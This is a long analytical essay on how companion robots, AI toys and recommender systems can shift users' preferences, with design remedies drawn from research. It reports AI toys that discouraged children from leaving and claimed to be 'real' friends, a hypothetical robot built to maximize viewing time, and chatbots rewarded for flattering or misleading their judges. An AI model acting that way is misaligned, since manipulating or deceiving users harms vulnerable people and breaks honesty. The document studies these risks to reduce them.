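In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her. Parfit suggested that she might reasonably think the older man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to the younger one. Similarly, if Ada told the robot in October never to let her give up walking, her cheerful approval of television in April would not obviously cancel that instruction.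 If the robot asks only the April Ada, it lets one side of the disagreement settle it. The same problem arose in deciding whether a robot should satisfy active Ada or settled Ada.

Sunstein writes that manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed. But the more thoroughly a robot changed Ada, the less likely she would be to object, and if it changed her standards along with her tastes, she would see nothing to complain about.

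Approval afterwards must still count in a change's favor. A bored eight-year-old might refuse piano lessons and be grateful for them at thirty, and it would be hard to defend her teacher without considering that gratitude. Her gratitude is more convincing if the process that changed her did not also produce it. For Ada, that means asking whether she would still approve if she knew how her taste had developed and could choose the walk as easily as in October. Someone could at least try this by telling her what the robot had done and making the walk that easy to choose again for a few weeks.

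### Four versions of Ada's robot

Suppose that Ada has one of four robots:

- The walking robot openly encourages walks because she asked it to.
- The drifting robot offers whatever she tends to accept, so it offers television more and more. Nobody at the company planned this.
- The sad robot sighs and droops when she puts her coat on, because she then stays in more often.
- The viewing-time robot comes from a company that earns money for every hour she watches and trained the robot to increase those hours.

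The table shows whether each robot manipulates her, according to each definition.

| What makes influence manipulative | Walking | Drifting | Sad | Viewing-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It engages too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Slightly, if television becomes automatic | Yes | Depends on its methods |
| It is intentional, hidden and exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, since nobody intends it | Only if she does not see through it | Yes, if it hides how it exploits her |
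| It is indifferent to revealing her reasons (Klenk) | Depends on how it picks its words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It mainly serves the system or its designer (Andriella and colleagues) | No | Unclear | Yes, if the maker gains | Yes |
| It uses methods she would not accept (Franklin and colleagues) | No | Depends on Ada | Almost certainly | Yes, unless she agreed to it |

The walking robot is the least controversial case, but Ada's request does not permit every method. If the robot falsely told her that the neighbour had exciting news, it would be deceiving her to serve her own goal. Under the definitions of Sunstein and of Susser and colleagues, this would be manipulation. Under Andriella and colleagues' definition it might not be, because the lie serves her, but it would still fail their transparency requirement for acceptable influence. Ada might even have wanted to be fooled. Sunstein regards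 consent as a central question, and mentions that smokers desperate to quit may benefit a great deal from manipulation.

The sad robot uses guilt and sulking, two tactics on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of everyday manipulation. Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery, such as Robert Noggle in an early paper, say that a manipulator induces beliefs, desires or emotions that do not fit the situation. Ada's guilt does not fit if the robot has no feelings to hurt. But if she knows that it has none and still can't bear to see it droop, it is no longer tricking her. Other philosophers see manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The robot still puts that kind of pressure on Ada, because she now feels a pang when she leaves the house. Casio's Moflin also droops when its owner neglects it, but people buy it as a pet and presumably expect this, whereas Ada wanted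 a companion and did not agree to feel guilty about seeing her friends.

The viewing-time robot and the drifting robot might make identical suggestions every evening for a year, so a definition based only on what happens to Ada would treat them the same. Payment also matters because the company behind the viewing-time robot would lose money by correcting its influence, whereas engineers who discovered the drift in the other robot would have no particular reason to keep it. If the viewing-time robot's company disclosed the payment arrangement on the box and explained how the robot used what it learned about Ada, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it would still serve the company.

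The definitions differ most on the drifting robot. This case is also the closest to the side effect that Franklin and Ashton described in their paper on persuasive robotics. The robot is manipulative under Klenk's definition because it offers television without regard to whether Ada has a reason to watch. It is not manipulative under the definition by Susser and colleagues because nobody intends the influence. Andriella and colleagues allow for unintentional manipulation, but it is hard to say whose interests the drift serves when the company gains nothing and Ada is getting what she accepts.

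In their paper on meta-preferences, Ashton and Franklin say that one might describe manipulation as an external party deliberately changing someone's preferences. The first three premises of their argument about robots describe an unintended side effect, which is not manipulation by that description, so the charge of manipulation depends on the fourth premise. Calling a robot manipulative when it changes preferences unintentionally requires a definition that doesn't require intent, such as Klenk's, but such a definition also counts a good deal of harmless influence as manipulation.

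Even if the drift isn't manipulation, it could still wrong Ada. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Anne Barnhill has argued that in practical ethics, identifying what is troubling about an influence often matters more than deciding whether it counts as manipulation. The troubling feature here is that Ada may lose her walks, and perhaps a friend, through a process that neither she nor the company is watching. The company might have an excuse if it had never heard of this possibility, but it would be negligent if it knew and still measured only how often she said yes.

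## Which users are most at risk, and what do they stand to gain?

Many users want a robot because they hope to change. A man recovering from a heart attack may want to become someone who exercises, and the parents of a shy child may hope that practising with a robot will make her keener to talk to other children. A company that knows its robot may change people could decide to sell one that leaves them as they are, but that robot would not give these users the change they want.

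### Robots that aim to change people

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthier behaviour, mostly exercise (22 studies) or better eating and drinking (nine). It sorts the robots' strategies into four groups.

| Family | What the robot does | Most common strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Helps people carry out an activity | Feedback on performance, usually praise (23 studies) |
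| Counselling | Gets people to think about why and how they might change | Recalling past successes (3 studies) |
| Social influence | Draws on roles, norms and groups | Claiming expertise or citing science (6 studies) |
| Persuasion-enhancing | Strengthens the other strategies | Gestures, eye contact or moving closer (13 studies) |

Counselling is the hardest method to call manipulative, because the robot asks people to reflect on their own reasons. But only three studies used it, and only five had the robot ask people to set a goal. One robot told people that its ideas about exercise were similar to theirs. Another goaded them with remarks such as "Can you even make it?", and the results suggest that this can work too. Someone might be glad she made the extra effort but still object to being goaded.

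The review gives better evidence of how roboticists try to change people than of whether they succeed. Of the 38 studies run in laboratories or in the field, 25 had only one session. The longest, on cardiac rehabilitation, ran for three to six months. About half of the 39 studies asked people how motivated they felt, often with a single question. Xu and colleagues did not assess how well the strategies worked, because the studies differed too much to compare.

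Single sessions are a particular problem for exercise robots, because health depends on what people keep doing. If Ada stretches only because her robot counts aloud, she will probably stop once the robot is gone. She is more likely to continue if she has come to enjoy stretching, or at least made a habit of it. An exercise robot may therefore have to change its user's preferences to do her lasting good.

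The evidence for personalised teaching is more direct. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues in which a robot taught English to native Spanish speakers. Students learned more when the robot ordered the lessons by what each student had already mastered. In another experiment, by Ligthart and colleagues, children whose robot used its memory of them stayed interested and grew closer to it, while those whose robot did not remember them gradually lost interest.

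A robot can also help and harm the same child. In the Qrobot trial, autistic children who kept their talking robot became less anxious but also less interested in other people, according to their guardians' ratings. A parent would have to weigh one effect against the other.

### How help turns into control

Andriella and colleagues describe the loss of autonomy as a gradual reduction in a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act for herself. A robot can cause this by helping too much, even if nobody coerces her. They trace this risk, and the risk of manipulation, through the stages of building and using a personalised robot.

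| Stage | How autonomy is at risk | How manipulation can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers let the robot take the initiative too often | Engineers make engagement or compliance the goal |
| Data collection | The data make the person seem frailer than she is | The robot collects responses that its own influence produced |
| Modelling | The user model underestimates what she can do | The user model gives too much weight to comfort and agreement |
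| Interaction | The robot does things she could do, or leaves out options | The robot selects what she hears in ways that steer her |

Suppose Ada's robot notices during her cold that she moves slowly and turns down walks. It classes her as frail, stops mentioning the walk and starts ordering her groceries. Each step is considerate, but by the time she is well again, she has not been to the shop for two months and is no longer sure she could manage the hill.

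All this might look like a success in the company's figures. If Ada accepts 80% of the robot's suggestions instead of 50% and talks to it for twice as long, the robot may have learned to make better suggestions, or she may have stopped trusting her own judgement. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot that anticipates people's needs and spares them effort will usually score higher on efficiency and engagement, even when it makes them less independent. The problem is worse with manipulation, because if engineers have trained a robot to increase engagement, manipulating users is one way for it to do so.

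Researchers would have to measure something else, such as whether people keep their skills and confidence over time. In Ada's case, they could count how often she goes out on days when the robot has suggested nothing. Even if they found that the robot had influenced her, they would still need to know whether the influence served her goals before calling it manipulation.

Andriella and colleagues consider manipulation a greater danger in long relationships, where small influences add up, than in single encounters, whose effects usually fade. They make an exception for the decision to buy or trust a robot, which can take a few minutes and be hard to undo. Open-ended relationships add to the risk because a companion robot can affect what news its user hears, how she spends her day and whom she sees. It is also harder to tell when a companion like Ada's has overstepped, because no single task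 defines its purpose, whereas a parent can check a reading tutor against the child's reading. But a long relationship also gives a robot more chances to correct an early mistake about its user.

They also argue that people scrutinise a robot least in the roles where it has most influence, such as therapist, tutor or carer. This is plausible, but the Toronto experiment with Pepper suggests a limit. People trusted the robot's help less when it was in charge, so a robot probably has more influence when it seems helpful than when it seems important.

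### Older people who live alone

Companion robots are most often meant for people like Ada. They may gain reminders, exercise, conversation and a prompt to ring a relative. They are also at risk because nobody else is there to notice a mistake. If Ada lived with her daughter, the daughter might ask why she had stopped going for walks.

According to Andriella and colleagues, people who are already isolated are especially likely to prefer a robot's company to a person's. A robot never gets frustrated and always has time, so a tired human carer may compare badly with it. But isolated people may also have more reason to turn to a robot in the first place, so this pattern alone does not show that robots make people withdraw.

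Older users may also welcome having fewer decisions to make. In an exercise study by Schneider and Kummert, which Yang and colleagues describe, one robot chose people's exercises and another let them choose. People trusted the robot that chose for them substantially more and found it warmer and more competent. They also volunteered more often to repeat the session with it. If Ada reacted the same way, her trust in the robot would grow as it took over her choices, so asking her whether she trusted it would not reveal a problem.

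Nine of the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed focused on older adults, compared with 19 on students or adults in general. Not every older person living alone wants a companion robot. Andriella and colleagues cite research in which some older adults found the idea infantilising and undignified. Relatives and public programmes should bear this in mind before giving someone a robot.

People who come to rely on a robot can lose an ability when they lose the robot. Someone who has let a robot manage her pills for four years may no longer have a system of her own. Andriella and colleagues therefore regard rebuilding the user's independence as part of retiring a robot responsibly. Users can lose a robot for ordinary reasons, such as a subscription lapsing because of an unpaid bill or a cut in a public budget.

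### People with dementia

Paro, a robotic seal, responds to touch and does not talk. Care homes use it to stimulate memory and reduce loneliness and depression in people with dementia. Andriella and colleagues cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without it. One case doesn't show how common such attachment is, and it may be harmless, since plenty of people sleep better with a familiar object. But this resident's sleep depended on a machine that could break down or that another resident might need.

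Dementia also undermines one of the main protections against manipulation, which is telling people how a robot influences them. Suppose Ada asks her robot to encourage her to walk, and a year later her memory has begun to fail. The robot still encourages her, but she no longer remembers asking, so an influence she understood and chose has become pressure she cannot explain. Explaining the robot's influence once, on the day it arrives, would not protect her.

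A care robot or the staff may also stop deferring to the user. Andriella and colleagues warn that the robot may infer what is good for her in the long run and put this ahead of what she says she wants. If that happens often enough, everyone involved may come to expect that she won't make her own decisions. But always doing what she says could harm her too. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a user with diabetes who wants to eat many ice lollies. They recommend that designers work with users, ethicists and experts in the field to decide how a robot should respond in such cases.

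It is hard to predict whether dementia makes a person's preferences easier to change. The memory experiment described earlier suggests that people come to like what they choose partly because they remember choosing it. This effect should be weaker in someone who forgets. But familiarity and habit may depend less on such memories, so a robot might still change what a person with dementia chooses to do in the evening, without the person knowing that they used to choose differently.

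### Children and AI toys

Preferences seem to change most easily when they are new, and many of a child's preferences are new. Children also went along with robots' wrong answers in the line-judging experiment, while adults showed no clear sign of doing so. These questions now arise in many homes because of toys that run on chatbots, some of which are small robots and others soft toys that talk but barely move.

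Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The toys remembered conversations and expressed affection. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it replied, "Of course." Bondu sent several messages to a tester who had stopped answering, and it responded to a worry about overuse by insisting, "I'm real as your friend". Some toys also limited free use to 30 hours a month, so a family might have to pay for a child to keep talking to the toy.

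In a separate poll of parents, 70% said it was very or extremely important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted it to be a companion, and 56% said they did not want this. Nearly half had bought or considered buying an AI toy or device, according to Common Sense Media. Many parents may therefore be buying a toy to help their child learn and getting one that behaves more like a friend.

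Tests by the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, provide similar evidence. FlowingData (2025) reported that when researchers said they had to go, two of the toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, a panda and a rabbit gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A teddy bear called Kumma, which had failed badly the year before, now cut such conversations short.

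These failures are mostly about safety, because learning where the knives are doesn't change what a child wants. But the filters on the panda and the rabbit became less reliable as conversations went on. A child may talk to a companion for hours, so a short test could miss a toy's worst behaviour, including attempts to keep a child from leaving.

Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, while 4% of parents of users said that a toy had said something inappropriate. It concluded that the true rate was much higher than parents reported. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of replies to adults who were partly looking for failures and the second is a share of families. Parents also miss a lot, and a third of those whose children used AI toys were unsure whether anything inappropriate had come up.

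The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it. The researchers cautioned that this might just be vivid imagination, and play sessions at a children's centre could not show whether the affection lasted. Most parents and educators in the project thought such toys could help children learn to communicate.

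Gabbo often responded badly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," it misheard and cheerfully changed the subject. The researchers worry that children will confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. Better adaptation would fix the misunderstanding, but children would also have more reason to confide in a toy that comforted them well.

Campaigners mainly fear that AI toys will replace other people. In November 2025 the children's advocacy group Fairplay advised families not to buy AI toys, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than 150 experts and organisations had endorsed the advice. A year later, a coalition of similar size asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests show that the toys are safe. The Qrobot trial gives some support to the fear that toys will replace people. However, it involved only autistic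 children, and many of the families who put the robot away also did more together.

Some children have already lost a robot companion because its maker failed. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Its $799 robot Moxie, which talked with children about their feelings, would stop working without the company's servers. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. Embodied later released software that let owners keep their robots running, but using it required technical skill.

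The tears show that the children were attached to Moxie, but not that it had harmed them, since children also cry when a good teacher leaves. A calm goodbye doesn't show that a child was unharmed, either. One child in the Qrobot trial soon got used to being without the robot, yet the trial suggests that such robots had been affecting how much children wanted other people's company, which parents would have missed if they had waited for signs of distress.

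### What it costs not to adapt

Many of these warnings rest more on argument than on measured harm. Andriella and colleagues developed their analysis partly from workshop debates among sixteen experts. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for one of the risks they describe, that robots will treat people as profiles to optimise. Their fear that users will lose skill and confidence is reasonable given the effects of other kinds of automation, but they give no figure for how often this happens to people with companion robots.

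That does not make the risks small. Andriella and colleagues also suspect that roboticists look for benefits more than for harms, and Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance three years earlier. Studies that measure only learning, trust and enjoyment will not detect that a child is losing interest in friends. The lack of long studies also weakens the case for these robots, because nobody has measured whether their benefits last.

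Refusing to personalise robots would also harm some users. A robot without a user model has to follow rules made for an average person, and the people most at risk from personalised robots are often far from average. Such a robot may speak too fast for someone with hearing loss or set exercises that a stroke patient cannot do. Letting users adjust the settings themselves helps least when they find menus difficult. Unpredictable changes in a robot's behaviour can distress some autistic children, so the robot has to learn how much novelty each child can tolerate. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which a robot adjusted its challenges and feedback to individual autistic children, who learned more as a result.

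How much a robot harms its user also depends on what it replaces. A user whose neighbour would walk with her may lose part of that friendship by spending evenings with the robot, while a user who has nobody would otherwise spend those evenings alone. The same robot, used for the same number of hours, could therefore make the first user lonelier but not the second. A rule that kept both from having one would protect the first but leave the second worse off.

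Adaptation is easiest to justify when the robot learns what a person can do. To help Ada exercise safely, it needs to know how far she can bend her knee and how loudly to speak to her, but not that she is most likely to say yes just after her daughter has called.

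## How can a robot be designed to limit its influence on preferences?

A robot that learns only what Ada can do, such as how far she can bend her knee, still needs an objective for deciding what to suggest at seven o'clock. If its designers have it maximize the sum of her satisfaction each evening, it will suggest television.

### Eight objectives

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which active Ada gives a walk 6 points and television 2, while settled Ada gives a walk 1 and television 9. Without the robot, she does whatever she prefers that day, so active Ada keeps walking and settled Ada keeps watching television.

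| Objective | How it scores a plan | Ada starts active | Ada starts settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening by her view at the time | Television, if the robot plans three or more evenings ahead | Television |
| Final reward | Every evening by her view at the end | Television | Television |
| Initial reward | Every evening by her view at the start | Walk | Television |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each evening by the view she would have had by then without the robot | Walk | Television |
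| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but only for plans under which her views develop as they would without the robot | Walk | Television |
| Myopic reward | Tonight only, by her view tonight | Walk | Television |
| Privileged reward | Every evening by one view that the designer has picked | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every possible view rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Walk | Television |

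Final reward gives the robot the most freedom to change Ada. Even a robot that plans only one evening ahead will choose television, because Ada has become settled by the time she judges the evening, and she gives it 9 points. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then be rewarded for flattering or misleading the people who judge it.

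If Ada is already settled, seven of the eight objectives keep her in front of the television, even if another robot put her there. Privileged reward brings back the walks only if the designer trusts active Ada's view. Natural-shifts reward could also bring them back, but only if the designer compared Ada with how she would be if she had never owned a robot, rather than how she would be if left alone from today.

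A robot that always follows its user's initial preferences can hold the user to views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants at the start and keeps acting on those preferences. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will go on encouraging them. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because he may confirm the views that the chatbot has encouraged.

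A robot can also change someone by serving the preferences he already has. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing to pursue it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will push him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing because he originally wanted to be one. Natural-shifts reward fails in the same way, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Privileged reward also fails if the designer privileges the preferences Derek had before he became a poet.

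The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid such cases by forbidding a great deal. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a policy π only if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

where EUθ is the expected total score as a person in state θ would judge it, and π₀ is doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the robot picks one that it cannot improve for one view without making it worse for another. Suppose Ada's robot finds a prettier route, which active Ada scores at 7 and settled Ada at 2. Both prefer it to the usual walk, so the robot may suggest it. But ParetoUD would not let the AI trainer nudge tired Diana off her sofa, because tired Diana hates the first nudge.

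Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a robot that had to pass it would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very cautious. They add that if doing nothing is the only policy that passes, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

Designers therefore have to choose between two risks. A robot that acts only when all of a person's possible selves agree can rarely help her. If it can act without that agreement, someone has to decide which influence is acceptable, and may get it wrong. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective avoids both risks, but they point out that people help friends whose wishes change, even with no theory of how to do it.

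### Predicting the change before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict how a new recommender system will change its users before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier versions of the system offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to predict each person's next choice from these records. The model has to estimate her current preferences first and then turn them into a choice, using a formula much like the one Ada's robot uses. In doing so, it learns how preferences tend to move after different offers.
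3. Let the new system make offers to a simulated person. The model predicts her choice, adds it to her history and estimates her next preferences, and the cycle repeats.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust. The paper uses two: no change at all, and the change that would follow if the system made its offers at random.

The designers can then train the system on a score with three parts. These measure how much the person would value what she gets according to her preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had if the offers had been random. In the experiments, the three parts had equal weight.

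The researchers tested this on simulated users. These users chose less randomly, and so engaged more, once their tastes had moved to certain points. In the table, the "penalised" systems learned from the three-part score, and the others learned from engagement alone.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-offer preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
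| Considers only the next step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead earned the most engagement by moving users to tastes their earlier selves would not have shared. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced the system's engagement by 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

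These systems trained directly on the simulated users, which no company could do with real people. When the researchers trained the penalised system on their learned model of the users instead, it did almost as well. But the learned model overestimated the total of the three scores for the system without a penalty, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the two systems correctly, so designers could use such a model to compare two versions of a robot, but should not rely on it to certify that one is safe.

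The simulated users' tastes changed according to a rule from economics, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Nobody knows whether the method would predict real people's behavior as well. It also requires a correct formula for how people choose, although a somewhat wrong formula did little damage in the tests.

Random offers from a companion robot don't accurately represent what would happen without a robot. Suppose the comparison robot suggests a walk or television at random and Ada accepts either. From the second evening on, she will be settled half the time. Averaged over her two views, television is then worth 5.5 points and a walk 3.5, so the part of the score meant to protect her walks favours television. If all three parts had equal weight, a robot that planned nine or more evenings ahead would lead her to television after a single walk. If the designers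 knew that Ada would keep walking without a robot and used that as the comparison, the same score would favour walks no matter how far ahead the robot planned.

### Removing the reason to change her

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the problem that it is hard to specify which preferences people ought to have. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify how it should be and the system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. Preferences are one of their main examples. Their approach is to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing preferences, rather than to penalise it for doing so.

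Ada's robot can raise its score by satisfying her current preferences, or by changing her preferences and satisfying the new ones. Farquhar and colleagues propose not rewarding the robot for the second. Designers first predict how Ada's preferences would develop if the robot followed some default behaviour. They then score each possible suggestion using those predicted preferences, while letting everything else respond to the suggestion as it normally would. If Ada would stay active under the default, walks score higher than television, so the robot suggests walks. The same calculation could reveal whether a robot was trying to change her, but here designers use it to train the robot.

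The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river. A robot with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. Similarly, if a cold, rather than the robot, had changed Ada's taste, the robot could accept the new taste and cater to it.

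Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict how a user's preferences would develop by default. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume that preferences stay as they are. The first is the most principled but requires a good simulation of the user. Except for effects that take only one step, designers cannot tell from experiments alone how much of a suggestion's benefit came through changed preferences, so they must also make assumptions.

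The team tested all three on simulated readers who became more interested in whatever a recommender system showed them. Each slowed the drift in the readers' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system shows people the same topics more often.

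A robot can therefore change Ada's preferences without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and that stability is hard to prove. The method therefore addresses Franklin and Ashton's fourth premise, about robots that benefit from changing people, but not the side effect described in their first three.

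Designers could also remove the incentive more bluntly, by making the robot's score independent of what the user does. Sagheb and colleagues found that influence, as they define it, arises only when the robot's actions affect the person's reward and the person's actions affect the robot's. If Ada's robot earned the same score whether she walked or watched television, it would gain nothing by steering her towards either. It could still record her choices to learn what suits her, but its maker would have to judge its success by something else, such as whether it gave her reminders on time.

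### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence its user up to a limit. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Here d is some measure of distance. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step t

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

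Suppose we measure how much Ada prefers walks to television, and set δmax at 0.5 units and B at 15. A robot that moves her preference by 0.5 units and leaves it there uses up its budget B after 30 evenings, while a lasting change of 0.1 units uses it up after 150. The budget therefore limits lasting changes more than passing ones. Kanwal and Tran present δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but the robot could make the full 0.5-unit change on the first evening.

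The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. If a robot were equally likely to make Ada much fonder of television or much fonder of walking, her average preference would not change. A robot that scores a point for each correct prediction could behave this way, since strong preferences of any kind would make her easier to predict.

A mistaken baseline could do more damage. Suppose Ada's knee is getting worse, and by spring she would like walking 1 unit less even without the robot. If the designers assumed that her taste would stay the same, the robot would have to push her back towards walking to stay within its limit, even though it had not caused the change. If they wrongly predicted that her taste for walking would fade, the robot could weaken it without that change counting towards the limit.

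A company could improve its baseline by pausing suggestions for some randomly chosen users who had agreed to this. That would show how tastes change on average without them, but not how Ada's would have changed. It also wouldn't settle which comparison is right. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is a bad standard for someone already heading towards harm, as with addiction.

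The budget is one of five constraints that Kanwal and Tran propose. Another forbids a system to make the user's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out falsely telling Ada that her neighbour has exciting news. A third requires the user to endorse the outcome, judged by her final preferences. As with final reward, a robot could meet this requirement by thoroughly changing those preferences. The paper reports no experiments and leaves others to decide how large the limits should be, how to measure distance and which baseline to use.

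### Asking the user

Ashton and Franklin criticise the methods of Carroll and Farquhar for ignoring meta-preferences, or what people want to want. An analysis of what caused a change in someone's preferences cannot show whether the person welcomed it. The influence budget has a similar weakness. A man recovering from a heart attack may buy a robot to help him become someone who enjoys exercise, and a tight budget would stop the robot just as it began to succeed.

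Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 model cannot directly represent such wishes. It lets Ada score walks and television, but not the change from being active to being settled. They suggest that a fuller model should let people evaluate these changes themselves.

Asking Ada is simpler than building such a model, but it still requires a comparison. If the robot asks whether she minds coming to like television more, a useful answer depends on how much of that change the robot would cause. If her knee would soon have kept her indoors anyway, forbidding the robot to suggest television would not save her walks. Ada can still say how she would like to change without a forecast. If she says she hopes to keep going for walks, the robot can favor them when it is unsure what to suggest.

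### Measures that makers can use now

Tomašev and colleagues observed in 2026 that personalised assistants still aim to satisfy a user's currently inferred preferences. Replacing that aim will take time, but makers can already change other parts of a robot. Andriella and colleagues recommend that makers first ask whether a robot needs to personalise its behaviour at all and, if so, which parts.

They give the example of a robot that provides cognitive training for older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It personalises the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement, and collects no data on anything else. It explains its recommendations and avoids emotional persuasion. Users can choose a different exercise or pause the adaptation, and therapists regularly check the user model for outdated assumptions. Such a robot has far fewer ways to change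 its user than a companion that can talk about anything.

**Goals that the user sets** can guide the robot instead of her latest choices. If Ada asks for help with walking regularly, the robot can keep offering the walk after three evenings of television. But a fixed goal works much like initial reward and can hold her to an earlier preference in the same way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Regular reviews would help. For example, the robot might ask Ada every three months whether she still wants the goal, at breakfast and without first praising quiet evenings. Andriella and colleagues would also require human approval before a robot starts proactive behaviour that can reduce independence, such as giving unnecessary reminders.

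**Showing a user the robot's model of her** lets her correct it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell a user it has inferred that she likes 1970s musicals, and list the films that led to this inference. If she disagrees, the system can treat those films as an anomaly. Andriella and colleagues stress that a robot should disclose what it has inferred as well as what it has recorded. Ada may know that the robot records her answers but not that it has inferred she is frail.

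Corrections from users can keep a user model accurate when their tastes change, as Liang and colleagues found when they tested agents. But the users in those tests were language models that reliably objected to mistakes. Real people might approve whatever their robot showed them, like the British adults who rarely edited an AI's account of their political opinions.

People can also try to correct a system by refusing what it offers, but this may take a lot of effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose a robot is scored on the hours Ada spends on whatever it suggests, and she watches television for three hours but walks for one. She would have to refuse television more than two thirds of the time before suggesting walks earned the robot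 a higher score. Each refusal means giving up an evening she would have quite enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead.

Shirali proved that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead a user needs to look. Ada's robot could have a button for saying "I'm watching this tonight, but don't take it as what I want." The result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has tried such a button on a companion robot.

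**Questions and trials that test old assumptions** would help with users who rarely object. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots keep trying alternatives instead of always repeating what has worked. Ada's robot could sometimes leave the screen off and offer the walk and television on equal terms. If it started by treating both possibilities as equally likely, it would need about 11 or 12 such evenings to be 95% sure whether she still preferred the walk by 1 unit or now preferred television by half a unit. At one evening a week, that would take nearly three months. Such trials need more care with some autistic children. Andriella and colleagues advise introducing novelty to them gradually and, where appropriate, with the help of carers or clinicians.

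**Forgetting** stops old evidence from outweighing new evidence. In the earlier example, a robot that had observed Ada prefer walks for 100 evenings needed about 100 more to detect that her preference had changed. If it halves the weight of its evidence every 14 evenings, it will need only about 14. Halving the weight every three evenings would be too fast, because the robot would then typically infer from a three-day cold that she preferred television.

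However, a robot that quickly discards old data about its user also adapts sooner to changes it has caused. And if it deletes its record of what Ada liked in October, nobody can use that record to check whether the robot changed her preferences. A maker could have the robot delete old data from its working model but give Ada a dated summary of her preferences to keep or destroy.

**Disclosure** can cover the robot's methods as well as its data. Andriella and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand and restricting emotional appeals to cases where the user or someone close to her has explicitly allowed them. Ada's robot might say that it is suggesting television because she accepted it on four of the last five evenings. This honest explanation might prompt her to think about those evenings, but it might also persuade her that she likes television if, as Ariely and Norton believe,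 people infer their preferences from their own behaviour. Adding that the screen was already on each time would make that mistaken inference less likely.

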